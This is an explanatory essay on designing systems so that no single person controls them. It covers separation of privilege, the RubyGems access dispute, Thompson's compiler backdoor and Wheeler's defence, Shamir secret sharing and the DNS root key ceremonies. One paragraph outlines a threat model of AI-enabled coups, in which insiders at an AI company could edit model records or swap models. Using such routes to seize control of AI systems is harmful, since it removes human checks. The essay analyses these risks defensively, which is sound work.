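# Removing root access: whether a system can be built so that no one controls it alone

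## What root access is and what it would mean to remove it

Root access is the power to read or change anything in a computer system, including its rules and its records. The term comes from Unix, a family of operating systems in which an account named "root" can override every permission on the machine. In nearly every system somebody has this power, whether an administrator, the holder of a key that approves software updates, or an owner who can give orders to both. For about fifty years engineers have looked for ways to take it away from individuals, either by splitting it among several people or by building systems that their makers cannot alter.

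In a hospital that keeps its patient records on one server, the chief administrator can read any patient's file. She can change a dose in a record, then change the log entry that shows the change. She can also replace the records software with a version that hides certain files, and delete the other administrators' accounts so that nobody can undo what she has done. These last two powers matter most because they let her defeat nearly any restriction the hospital might place on her. For example, if the software stops her from reading her neighbours' files, she can install different software.

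The administrator is a *controller* of the system, meaning any person, company or state that can change how it behaves. She is rarely the only one, since the vendor that ships the software updates is also a controller, as is a government that can order the vendor to ship a particular update. The administrator's account is a *single point of control*, meaning a key, account, machine or office that is enough by itself to take over the system. She is also an *insider*, meaning anyone who already has legitimate access, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. A *lock-out* is an arrangement meant to stop even the system's own operators from acting alone.

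Insiders make this harder than guarding against outsiders. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder thought the biggest complication in securing a shared computer was that the intruder may be a legitimate user.

### Alone, unseen, or at all

People who want to remove root access may want to prevent anyone from using it alone, using it unseen, or using it at all.

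Preventing anyone from acting alone is the oldest of these aims. Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a weapon fires only if two people give the correct command. Accountants use a similar rule, which Nick Szabo, an early designer of digital money, calls "the principle of required conspiracy" in his undated essay *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims*. The sales desk takes the order, the warehouse ships the goods, somebody else receives the payment, and all of them report to the accounts department. The accounts department can then spot a delivery with no matching payment, so an employee who wants to pocket the money needs an accomplice.

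A weaker requirement is that no one can act unseen. The administrator keeps her powers, but using them leaves traces. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will notice the damage. They added that computers lack this property, since a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record of it. People read even a perfect log only after the event, when a patient, for example, may already have received the wrong dose.

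If no one can act on the system, no one can abuse it or repair it. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about a mild form of this problem, in which a member of the finance department falls ill and nobody else can open the budget file. They noted that, worse, somebody could accidentally create a file that no one has permission to open.

A designer can easily provide one of these properties while thinking they have provided another. Two clerks who each hold one of a vault's two keys can still agree to empty it in secret, and an administrator can still act alone even if every command appears on a public screen. Saltzer and Schroeder described a mechanism that could serve either purpose, a "prescript", which is a condition the system applies whenever somebody with higher authority tries to change who has access to what. The system might do nothing, log the person's name, wait a day, wait until a second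 person attempts the same change, or wait for a signal from one designated outsider, on the model of a court order. That list includes most of the devices designers use today.

The same paper contains two principles that security engineers still repeat. *Separation of privilege* holds that a mechanism with two keys is sturdier than one with a single key, because the keys can go to different people or organisations, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing this out in 1973. *Least privilege* holds that every program and user should work with the fewest powers the job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. The paper lists eight principles in all, which Saltzer and Schroeder offered as warnings, not absolute rules. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew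 out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn the year before the paper from Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. Separation of privilege and least privilege reduce root access but don't remove it, because somebody still decides who gets which privileges.

### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

Since 1975 cryptographers have added tools that make some of these arrangements much harder to cheat.

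A *hash* is a number of fixed length, computed from a file of any length, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, the hash function that the digital currency Bitcoin uses, produces a hash of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. The hospital can use this to protect its log. Each evening it computes a hash of the day's entries together with the previous evening's hash, and prints the result in a newspaper. If the administrator later edits an entry from March, the hashes of her version will no longer match those printed on that day or any day since. Szabo described logs built on this principle and noted that a forger can still enter a false record when the event takes place.

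A *digital signature* depends on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. She signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature is only indirect evidence of who signed, because a thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

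A *blockchain* is a shared record that many computers hold at once. Transactions go into it in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so tampering with an old transaction visibly breaks the chain. *Validators* check and order the transactions. *The invisible politics of Bitcoin* (De Filippi and Loveluck, 2016) explains how this works in Bitcoin, where validators are called miners. Miners race to solve a hard numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and receives new bitcoins. If two versions of the record compete, the longer one wins. Nobody appoints miners, and anyone with computers can become one. But miners who together hold more than half of the computing power can decide which transactions get in.

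A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain and run by all of the blockchain's validators. It might hold a sum of money and release it on a certain date. Because the validators compare results, no single operator can make the program do something else. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea, data that only a particular program may touch. In their example of a teacher's grade book, students can look up their own marks, assistants can enter new marks, and only the instructor can change existing ones. The people who ran a 1975 computer could in principle bypass such a program, but a smart contract doesn't run on a single computer where they could do this.

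### Who can change the rule about changing the rules?

Many smart contracts, however, come with an *upgrade key*, a key or vote that can replace the software. Designers have good reason to include one, because programs contain mistakes. But whoever holds the upgrade key is in the same position as the hospital administrator.

This is an instance of a general regress argument. Every rule has some procedure for changing it, and whoever controls the procedure controls the rule. Suppose the hospital requires two signatures for every change to a patient's record. That requirement is itself a setting on the server, so anyone who can edit the setting alone can lower it to one signature, change the record, and then restore the setting. The hospital can add another rule to protect the setting, but then somebody can change that rule.

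Saltzer and Schroeder encountered the regress in the practical question of whether a user named O'Hara had any way to access file X. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara is on the list of people who may open the file, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on upwards. In one design they described, the regress ends at a topmost list, which in their example names only the system administrator.

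The argument is sound, but it proves only that a system always has a highest level of control, not that one person must hold it. Designers have tried three other arrangements.

They can fix the rule forever. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for something close to this in a New Year's Day post reported by Fortune (2026), which called for applications that pass a "walkaway test" by continuing to work after their makers leave. Later that month, he applied the test to Ethereum itself. The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers* reports his view that an application should be like a hammer, which belongs to its buyer. But no application can be like that if the blockchain underneath depends on updates from a vendor, "even if that 'vendor' is the all core devs process", through which Ethereum's main developers agree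 on changes. According to Bitcoinist's *Buterin Puts Ethereum On Notice*, Buterin does not want to freeze Ethereum now, only to reach a point where it could safely stop changing. That is a weaker property than a rule nobody can change, because developers may still be able to alter a system that would keep working without them.

They can divide the procedure. Szabo's essay describes a quorum, in which several people hold shares of a key and a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. This is generally called a *k-of-n scheme*, where k is the minimum and n is the number of holders. The regress then ends at a group. How much protection this gives depends on how independent the holders are. If five employees hold the shares and all answer to the same boss, that boss has nearly the same control as someone who holds the whole key.

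Or they can let people leave. If users can copy the system and carry on under different rules or leaders, which programmers call a *fork*, whoever controls the original has a reason to be careful. De Filippi and Loveluck note that if Bitcoin's developers published a change that miners and users disliked, they could refuse to run it. This works better for software than for the hospital, because patients can't copy a hospital.

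### Whether code can bind its makers

Behind these replies lies a disagreement about whether the whole project makes sense.

Szabo, a persistent optimist on this question, imagined the perfect intermediary in *The God Protocols* (1997) as a deity who takes in everyone's information, works out the right answer, and tells each person only what they need to know. Human intermediaries fall short of this, and the hope is that cryptography can do the same job with no one in charge. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo argued that a designer who assumes a trusted third party adds a weakness to the design and will have to fix it by other means. Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner have since made the same case in a "Trustless Manifesto", which Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles* summarises as a call for systems that rely on mathematics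 and consensus instead of people or platforms.

Bitcoin offers some support for this. When its pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, left in 2011, control of the official code passed to his chosen successor, Gavin Andresen, who shared it with four other developers. In August 2015 Andresen and a colleague, Mike Hearn, released a version of the software that would raise the maximum block size from one megabyte to eight if miners signalled support in 75% of the latest thousand blocks. Too few people adopted it for Andresen to change the limit, and the project had failed by the following January.

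De Filippi and Loveluck drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same dispute. They separate governance *by* the infrastructure, the rules the software applies to everyone, from governance *of* the infrastructure, the process of deciding those rules. In Bitcoin, the software applied its rules with no one in charge, but a handful of developers decided which changes went into the official version and presented partly political choices as technical ones. Supporters of larger blocks were banned from the most popular Bitcoin websites. Mining had also become concentrated, and by 2016 a few large pools, in which miners combine their computing power, controlled over three quarters of the network.

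*Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (Walch, 2019), a law professor's study of who holds power in blockchains, provides the most striking evidence on this side. On 17 September 2018, five Bitcoin developers learned of a bug that could let an attacker disable parts of the network. They told four others, one of whom realized that it could also let someone create bitcoins beyond the supposedly absolute limit of 21 million. At most eleven people knew this when the group decided to publish a repair, describe it as a fix for the milder problem only, and urge miners to install it at once. One major mining pool installed it within twenty minutes of hearing from them. The public learned of the more serious problem three days later. Bitcoins were worth more than $108 billion in total at the time.

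Walch does not blame the developers, who may well have saved the currency. But she argues that a system in which a dozen people can do this has controllers. In her words, "secrets reveal centralization". Calling a system decentralized also has legal consequences. In June 2018 an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited Ethereum's "decentralized structure" in concluding that sales of its currency were not securities transactions. Walch argues that the word acts as a "Veil of Decentralization" that shields developers and miners from liability.

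Part of the quarrel is about the word "decentralization". Buterin has distinguished several meanings of it, which Łukasz Jonak, an analyst at the University of Warsaw's DELab, summarises. A system can run on many computers (architectural decentralization) without many parties controlling it (political decentralization), as when one company runs ten thousand servers.

Walch is right about what happened in 2018, and fixing the rules for ever would have been a problem here, since a Bitcoin that nobody could change would have kept the bug. Still, the developers had less power than a lone administrator. They could write the repair but, as Walch concedes, they could not make anyone run it, so they needed the miners. Szabo's phrase "required conspiracy" allows for this, because it implies that a large enough conspiracy would succeed. It is therefore more useful to ask how large a system's *smallest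 controlling group* is than whether the system has controllers. This group is the fewest independent parties who could take over the system by acting together, and for the hospital it consists of one party.

AI has made the question more urgent. Until now, root access to a government's computers has not been enough to control the government, because soldiers, clerks and engineers had to carry out orders, and any of them could refuse, stall or call a journalist. If AI systems did the same work, a few people could command an enormous workforce without having to persuade it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) centres on this danger. The hospital administrator's powers have close equivalents at an AI company, where somebody may be able to read what users type, edit the record of what a model did, swap the model for one that follows different orders, and lock out the colleagues who would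 object.

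## Listing who can change what

Before anyone can remove root access from a system, they have to find out who has it. The first step is to list everything that can be used to change the system: the data, the code, the machines that turn code into running programs, the signing keys that mark an update as genuine, the hardware, the cloud accounts, the domain names, the rulebook, and the power to hire and dismiss staff. People tend to leave out the last two because they don't look technical, but a manager who can replace an administrator with a friend can get the administrator's access through that friend.

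For each asset, the designer then asks who could change it alone, who could regain that power after losing it, and who would notice a change. The second question helps find people whom a list of accounts would miss, such as a former employee whose phone still receives the password-reset codes. The third helps the designer decide what to fix first, since a change that nobody notices can do harm for months.

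### Counting the smallest controlling group

With these answers, the designer can work out the size of the smallest controlling group. The designer first lists every route to a takeover and the accounts each route requires. Beside each account, the designer lists everyone who could operate it: the person who holds it, that person's employer, the firm that manages their laptop, and the supplier that can reset their login. The designer then finds the smallest number of parties who could together operate all the accounts a route requires. The lowest number for any route is the size of the smallest controlling group.

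Suppose a small online booking service has five administrators, Amara, Ben, Carla, Dev and Elif, and any three of them must approve a change to the software. Despite this rule, one party can change the software alone. The firm that manages all five laptops can install a program that approves the change from three of them overnight, without the administrators' agreement. Amara, Ben and Carla also work for the same company, so their managing director could order all three to approve, though they might refuse. The inventory also includes several other ways for one party to take over.

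| Asset | Who could change it alone? | Who could restore that power to themselves? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Ben, who owns the code-hosting account and can switch off the three-approval rule | Ben, for as long as he owns the account | The others, if they read the settings log |
| Cloud account | Carla, who has the master password | Dev, who reads the mailbox that receives password resets | Carla, at her next login |
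| Laptops | The firm that manages them | The same firm, through software already installed | Probably nobody |
| Domain name | The founder, who left two years ago but registered it personally | The founder, by calling the company that sold it | Customers, when the site changes |

If Ben gives up sole ownership of the code-hosting account, the minimum number of parties needed to change the system is still one, because the other routes remain. It rises to two only when no single party has a route left. Recording the number of one-party routes also helps, because otherwise months of useful work will seem to have achieved nothing.

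### The RubyGems dispute

In September 2025 Ruby Central, a nonprofit, discovered that its list of who could change what was incomplete. It ran and paid for RubyGems.org, a site where programmers who use the Ruby language share packages of code called gems. They download the gems using two programs, RubyGems and Bundler. The maintainers of the code were mostly long-standing volunteers, some of whom Ruby Central also paid.

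The code was in an organisation account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and above that was an "enterprise" account. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (Schneeman, 2026) names the five people who administered the enterprise account: André Arko, Samuel Giddins, Martin Emde, Hiroshi Shibata and Colby Swandale. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, was not one of them and had to ask someone else whenever he wanted to change anybody's access. Schneeman wrote the report for Ruby Central, whose open source committee he joined after the events, but he used GitHub's access logs as well as interviews.

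The site itself ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025), three people could open the vault that held the password to the AWS root account. Two were current staff and the third was Arko.

Relations between Arko and Ruby Central had worsened all summer. He had resigned from an advisory role in June but kept a paid job as a backup on-call engineer. In August, when Ruby Central wanted to save the cost of that job, he offered to do it for free in exchange for the site's download logs, which contained users' IP addresses. Ruby Central objected on ethical and legal grounds. Arko says he wanted only information about companies. That month he and Giddins also launched a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler, and Giddins gave notice. Ruby Central's *Our Stewardship* says that an access review had found many systems under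 one individual's control.

On 10 September, at Haught's request, Shibata removed Arko, Giddins and Emde as enterprise administrators and added Haught, without needing anyone else's consent. Ellen Dash, a maintainer, wrote in *Ruby on Rails in danger?* (2025) that he had removed every other maintainer, but according to the log Swandale kept the role. On 14 September Arko said that he would find someone to restore his permissions whether Ruby Central approved or not. Ruby Central didn't know whom he meant, so it began to doubt everyone who could still restore them. The two sides agreed to a truce, and on 16 September Shibata gave the three their access back. Emde told Brockmeier, in *The RubyGems.org takeover* (2025), that any of the three could then have removed Haught and Shibata.

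The truce ended on 18 September, when Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the live site, their control of the GitHub organisation and their ability to change the code. The board included the code because some GitHub teams also had power over the site. One team could deploy new versions of it, and another could use an admin panel to change who owned a gem, reset passwords or run any command on the database. Some of the people making the decision did not fully understand that GitHub team membership gave this power, and Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing anyone.

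Haught then removed four people from the enterprise account. One was David Rodríguez, Bundler's most prolific contributor, who was supposed to keep the access he had held before the dispute. Haught did not know that removing people at that level would also remove them from every team and repository below it. He couldn't undo this because each person had to accept a new invitation, and none did. Six maintainers eventually left.

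Ruby Central had removed too much access on GitHub, but on AWS it cancelled Arko's personal credentials without changing the root password. Early on 19 September someone used that password to log in, changed it, and took privileges away from other users. Ruby Central found out on 30 September, when Arko emailed to say that he still had access. Seven minutes later a blogger, Joel Drapper, published screenshots showing that access. Ruby Central found that the password in its vault no longer worked, and regained the account within minutes by resetting the password.

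Ruby Central described this as an unsuccessful attempt to lock out its staff. In *The RubyGems "security incident"*, Arko (2025) says that he was the engineer on call and locked the account down in case attackers had hijacked somebody's login, after his colleagues had lost their access, regained it and lost it again within nine days. He points out that he left the account's email address under Ruby Central's control, and the ease of the password reset supports his version. But he also says he realized within a couple of days that the removals were deliberate, and Ruby Central heard nothing from him about the root account until the 30th.

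Ruby Central and Arko also disagree about what Ruby Central missed. Ruby Central said it had correctly removed Arko from its password manager but had not considered that he might have a copy of the password elsewhere. Arko says it removed him from the wrong vault. The site's operators used a vault called "RubyGems", but Ruby Central had removed his access to one called "Ruby Central". He also still owned Ruby Central's GitHub organisation, and on 5 October he reported that other shared AWS credentials still worked. Ruby Central says in its review that it revoked all the old credentials on 30 September, so at least one of these statements is wrong.

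Brockmeier, who heard from several maintainers, concluded that Ruby Central had a reasonable claim to the site but found no sign that the maintainers had ever given it authority over RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central argued that it couldn't answer for the site's security without controlling the code. Some maintainers blamed pressure from a sponsor, Shopify. Ruby Central denied that sponsors had directed it, although one of its board members wrote that the organization had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding. In October 2025 the Ruby language's core team took over both programs.

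Ruby Central's board said in March 2026 that an independent audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed. Arko replied in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* (2026) that three reviews had found no evidence of harm to users' data or to gems. That is true, but it is weaker evidence when the logs are missing. Arko wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (2026) that, as of July, Ruby Central had still not withdrawn its threat to sue him.

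Before the dispute, any one of five people could take over the GitHub account. By 24 September 2025, Shibata, Swandale, Haught and a member of Ruby Central's board could each do so. Ruby Central may well have preferred these four, and it could finally read the access logs. But the smallest group that could control the account was still one person.

### Splitting up the administrator's job

The usual first remedy is *separation of duties*, dividing a powerful job among several people so that none of them can do all of it. Ruby Central had a modest version in mind. Haught wanted to move the repositories that controlled the live site out of the shared organisation, so that someone could maintain the code without having power over the site. Former operators told Drapper that about half an hour's work on the deployment tool's settings would have stopped outsiders from deploying code.

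Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, takes the idea much further. His design is for a controversial open letter that stays secret until enough people have signed it. If 200 professors sign by the deadline, for example, all their names come out together, and otherwise none do. A single administrator of such a letter could read the list, alter it, suppress it or leak it to the professors' employer. Cashman, a researcher at MIT's business school, divides the work like this:

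- An architect fixes the wording, the threshold and the deadline before anyone signs, and never receives a signature.
- A registrar checks who is eligible and gives each person one credential, but does not learn who uses it.
- A collection service receives the signatures in encrypted form, rejects duplicates and counts the rest. It can't read the names. Each submission comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that an eligible person has signed without revealing who.
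- An auditor settles complaints. Signers get a receipt, so anyone whose signature goes missing can prove that the service accepted it.
- Several trustees each hold a share of the decryption key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to open the list.

Nobody in this arrangement can leak the names alone, but enough trustees could agree to open the list early, or refuse to open it after the letter succeeds. A dishonest registrar could issue credentials to invented people and push the count past the threshold, so Cashman wants audits of the registrar too. He warns that good cryptography doesn't protect against an administrator who can change the program. If the same company wrote the software for all the trustees, a single party might still control everything. The parts of the design exist in prototypes and related systems, but someone would still have to combine and test them.

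### A controller inside the compiler

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, isn't enough to show that nobody has tampered with the program. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how he could log in to a Unix machine as any user without leaving a trace in its source code.

The trick depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is itself a program, and each new version is often compiled with the previous one. Thompson added code to a compiler that recognized the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password. Anybody reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code, which recognized the compiler's own source code and put both additions into the new compiler. He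 compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both additions from the source. After that, compiling the clean source code still produced a compiler with both additions, which continued to put the secret password into the login program.

The programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that the code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Cox rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code and could still log in as root with the password "codenih". The corrupt compiler was 12,918 bytes long, against 10,724 for the clean one. In the 1970s, Thompson had arranged for another group to copy the compiler, and the group realized that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow whenever it compiled itself.

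An inventory of accounts and passwords would miss someone who hid a backdoor in the compiler years ago and has since left. That person could still control the system after every password had been changed.

For a long time people assumed that the attack had no good answer. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), provided one that uses a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler, A, was built by compiling its own source code. The check then has three steps:

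1. Compile A's source code with the second compiler. The result, B, consists of different instructions from A, because another compiler produced them, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

The two match exactly if A has not been tampered with, because programs that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. They differ if A contains Thompson's additions, because B came from clean source code and a compiler without those additions. Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler deliberately corrupted for the test.

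The test assumes that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and that the second compiler contains no trick that affects the test. The second compiler needn't be trustworthy in any other way, and the defender can choose it, or even write it, after the attack. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, so one dishonest supplier is usually no longer enough.

The check shows only that the source code accurately describes the compiler. Someone still has to read the source code, because it may openly contain something harmful. Hardware is also a problem, because comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Wheeler cites a 2016 University of Michigan demonstration of processor sabotage that a single chip factory employee could carry out.

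Cox adds that hardly anyone checks whether the programs they download match the published source code, and that attackers have far easier options than Thompson's compiler attack. Most organisations should probably look for forgotten passwords before checking their compilers.

### Signs that the list is incomplete

A list that names the holder of each account but no mailboxes or phone numbers leaves out the recovery routes. The reset that rescued Ruby Central's AWS account could also have worked for anyone else who could read the account's email and pass the second login check. The list therefore needs a row for each account's recovery mailbox and another for whoever administers the mail system.

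Staff sometimes share a "break-glass" password for emergencies when the normal login fails. Removing someone's access to the password vault doesn't erase a copy they've already made, so the password has to be changed whenever someone who has seen it leaves. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) called the organization's failure to do this a "procedural lapse in credential management".

Access that no one needs for their current job is also easy to miss. In August 2025 Arko created a token, a kind of password for programs, that could reach every repository in the RubyGems organisation, including the private ones. When Ruby Central cleared out the GitHub teams that controlled the site and its infrastructure, it removed fifteen people. Twelve had last contributed code between 2015 and 2022, and two had never contributed any. Services registered to one person cause similar trouble. Ruby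 Central asked Arko to hand over two such services, but he replied that he couldn't because Ruby Central had disabled the Google account he needed.

The list should include the organisation's suppliers as well as its own staff. A cloud provider or code-hosting company may be able to let a locked-out customer back in, so its support staff, or a stranger who can convince them, may be able to let in somebody else. The designer should ask each supplier who can restore access, what proof they require, and whether they warn the customer first.

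## Splitting one key among several holders

When an inventory shows that one person holds a key that can take over the system, the designer can split that key so that several people must cooperate to use it. Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to do this. If three people each know four characters of a twelve-character password, each has only eight left to guess, and if one forgets their part, nobody can log in.

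The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a much better method in 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*. In his k-of-n scheme, each of the n holders has a number as their share. Any k shares are enough to recover the secret, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

### Shamir's method

The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and its owner wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. She picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The holders' shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

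The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means numbers wrap round after 16, like hours on a clock, so 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. These three shares are too small to wrap, but a fourth holder's would be 7 + 12 = 19, which counts as 2.

If the first and third holders meet, they know the line has a height of 10 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 3. It rises by 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret.

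Without another share, the first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 9 with a slope of 1, or 12 with a slope of 15, since 27 wraps round to 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Without the wrapping, a holder with a share of 10 on a rising line would know that the secret was below 10.

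Three points determine a parabola, so for a 3-of-n scheme the owner adds a random multiple of x². Each further increase in k adds another term. Real systems replace 17 with a prime dozens of digits long.

The basic scheme doesn't detect false shares. If the third holder hands in 12 instead of 16, the calculation gives 9, and the first holder can't tell that this is wrong. The third holder, who has now seen the first holder's share, can work out the real secret in private. Later versions add public values that holders can use to check each other's shares.

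### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's method protects a key only while nobody is using it. To sign something, the holders have to combine their shares, and the computer that combines them then has the whole key. Anyone who runs that computer, or has broken into it, can copy the key and use it without the holders. The owner who split the key can do the same, since she knew it beforehand.

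*Threshold signatures* remove the first of these problems. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and k parts combine into a valid one, so the key never exists in one place. This works because Shamir's secret is a weighted sum of k shares. For the first and third holders, whose shares are 10 and 16, the weights are 10 and 8, and the sum is 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228, which is 7 modulo 17.

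In a toy signature scheme, the signature is the key times the message. With a key of 7 and a message of 5, the signature is 35, which wraps to 1. The first holder computes 10 × 10 × 5, which wraps to 7, and the third computes 8 × 16 × 5, which wraps to 11. The two results add up to 18, which wraps to 1, the correct signature. This scheme isn't secure, because anyone could divide the signature by the message to get the key. Real schemes do similar sums with operations that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

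*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes several schemes of this kind. Some need only one round of messages, so holders can reply in their own time, but others need several rounds and more coordination. Some schemes produce a correct signature even if a few holders misbehave. Speed depended mostly on the choice of scheme in small groups, but network delays mattered more in large ones.

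*Joint key generation* deals with the owner who knew the key at the start. Suppose Amara, Ben and Carla each choose a line in secret:

- Amara chooses 4 + 2x.
- Ben chooses 9 + 5x.
- Carla chooses 11 + 13x.

Each holder sends each of the others one point on the sender's own line. Amara, the first holder, has 6 from her own line and receives 14 from Ben and 7 from Carla. Her share is the sum, 27, which wraps to 10 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 24 + 20x, which modulo 17 is the same 7 + 3x as before. The key is therefore 7, but none of the three knows it. Barbaraci and colleagues consider this more secure than relying on a trusted dealer to hand out shares, though arguably more complex. That complexity is a risk, since they also warn that a minor programming mistake can ruin the security of a whole system.

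Holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. They jointly create a random line that passes through zero, say 5x, and add it to the old one. The new line is 7 + 8x, so the shares become 15, 6 and 14 while the secret stays at 7. A thief who stole the first holder's share before the renewal (10) and the third holder's share after it (14) would calculate a secret of 8 instead of 7. Renewal works only if the holders delete their old shares, and it doesn't help if the thief already has k shares from the same period.

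### Accounts that count signatures

A *multi-signature account* avoids most of this mathematics. Each holder has their own complete key, and the account, which is often a smart contract, pays out only when k holders have signed.

A multisignature account makes a claim of shared control easier to check. Its rule and signatures are on the public blockchain, so an outsider can see, for example, that the account needs three of five keys and which three approved a payment. A threshold signature usually looks the same as one made by a single person, so outsiders can't tell from it how many holders there are, who took part, or whether somebody once rebuilt the key and kept a copy.

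Threshold signatures work with systems that accept only one signature, and they let the holders keep their arrangements private. The holders can also replace a colleague by issuing new shares, without changing the public key. Replacing a holder of a multi-signature account requires changing its list of keys, and anyone who can replace the account's software can change that list or the threshold. Neither method shows whether the keys belong to different people, since one person can create five keys in a minute.

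### Choosing k and n

If a key is split into n shares and any k of them can rebuild it, a higher k makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. A thief needs k shares, and the key cannot be rebuilt once n − k + 1 shares are lost.

Suppose each holder of a 3-of-5 key has a 5% chance of being hacked this year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular three are hacked and the other two aren't is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.0113%. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three holders are hacked is about 0.113%. Including the small chance of four or five being hacked, the chance that at least three are hacked is about 0.12%.

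The table also assumes a separate 5% chance that each holder loses their share.

| Scheme | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the holders lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The 5-of-5 scheme requires every holder's consent, so a mishap by any one of them can destroy the key, and the chance of that happening is almost one in four.

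The figures in the middle column depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent. If one firm manages all five holders' laptops, and that firm also has a 5% chance of being hacked, the risk to the 3-of-5 key rises from 0.12% to about 5.1%, which removes nearly all the benefit of having five holders. Adding more holders won't restore that benefit if the same firm manages their laptops too.

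So k should be larger than the number of shares that any one party can reach, and n − k should be at least the number that any one accident could destroy. In the booking service, three of the five administrators work for the same company, so k has to be at least four. But then losing any two shares would make the key unrecoverable, and the chance of that is 2.3% on the same assumptions. Replacing one of the three colleagues with an outsider would be better.

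If thieves can collect shares over five years, each holder's risk grows from 5% to about 23%, and the chance of losing a 3-of-5 key to thieves grows to 8%. If the holders renew their shares every year, so that thieves have to start again, the chance of losing the key to thieves over the five years is about 0.6%. Regular checks also reduce the risk of loss, because the holders can replace one missing share before two more disappear.

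### The key to the internet's address book

The best-documented split key protects the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that these addresses are genuine. The chain of signatures starts with a single root key, which signs the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the top level of the DNS. Anyone who could secretly use the root key could make false addresses pass the check.

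ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key through its subsidiary PTI. Two sites, in California and Virginia, hold copies of the key inside *hardware security modules*, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the key holders, these modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if somebody tampers with them. This is another answer to the problem of rebuilding a key, because the whole key stays inside a device that no one person can switch on.

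IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven *crypto officers* to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, whose cards stay there in safe deposit boxes. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer keeps the key to a box. The published policy gives the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locks and the witnesses.

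IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists more than a decade of ceremonies, usually four a year. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places the August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo, California. The Virginia site is in Culpeper. At a typical ceremony, the officers unlock their boxes and check the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. ICANN's staff then follow a written script to sign the next three months' working keys, while the officers watch and a camera streams everything to the public. This procedure makes it hard for anyone to use the key alone or in secret.

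Another seven people hold shares of a key that decrypts the backups, which makes 21 outsiders in all, as speakers explained at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Recovery needs five of these seven. The officers have to meet several times a year, so a low threshold lets them work when some can't travel. The recovery cards leave the building and are rarely needed, so a higher threshold causes little inconvenience. Each year the holders of these cards have to prove they still have them, and every five years they bring them in for testing or replacement.

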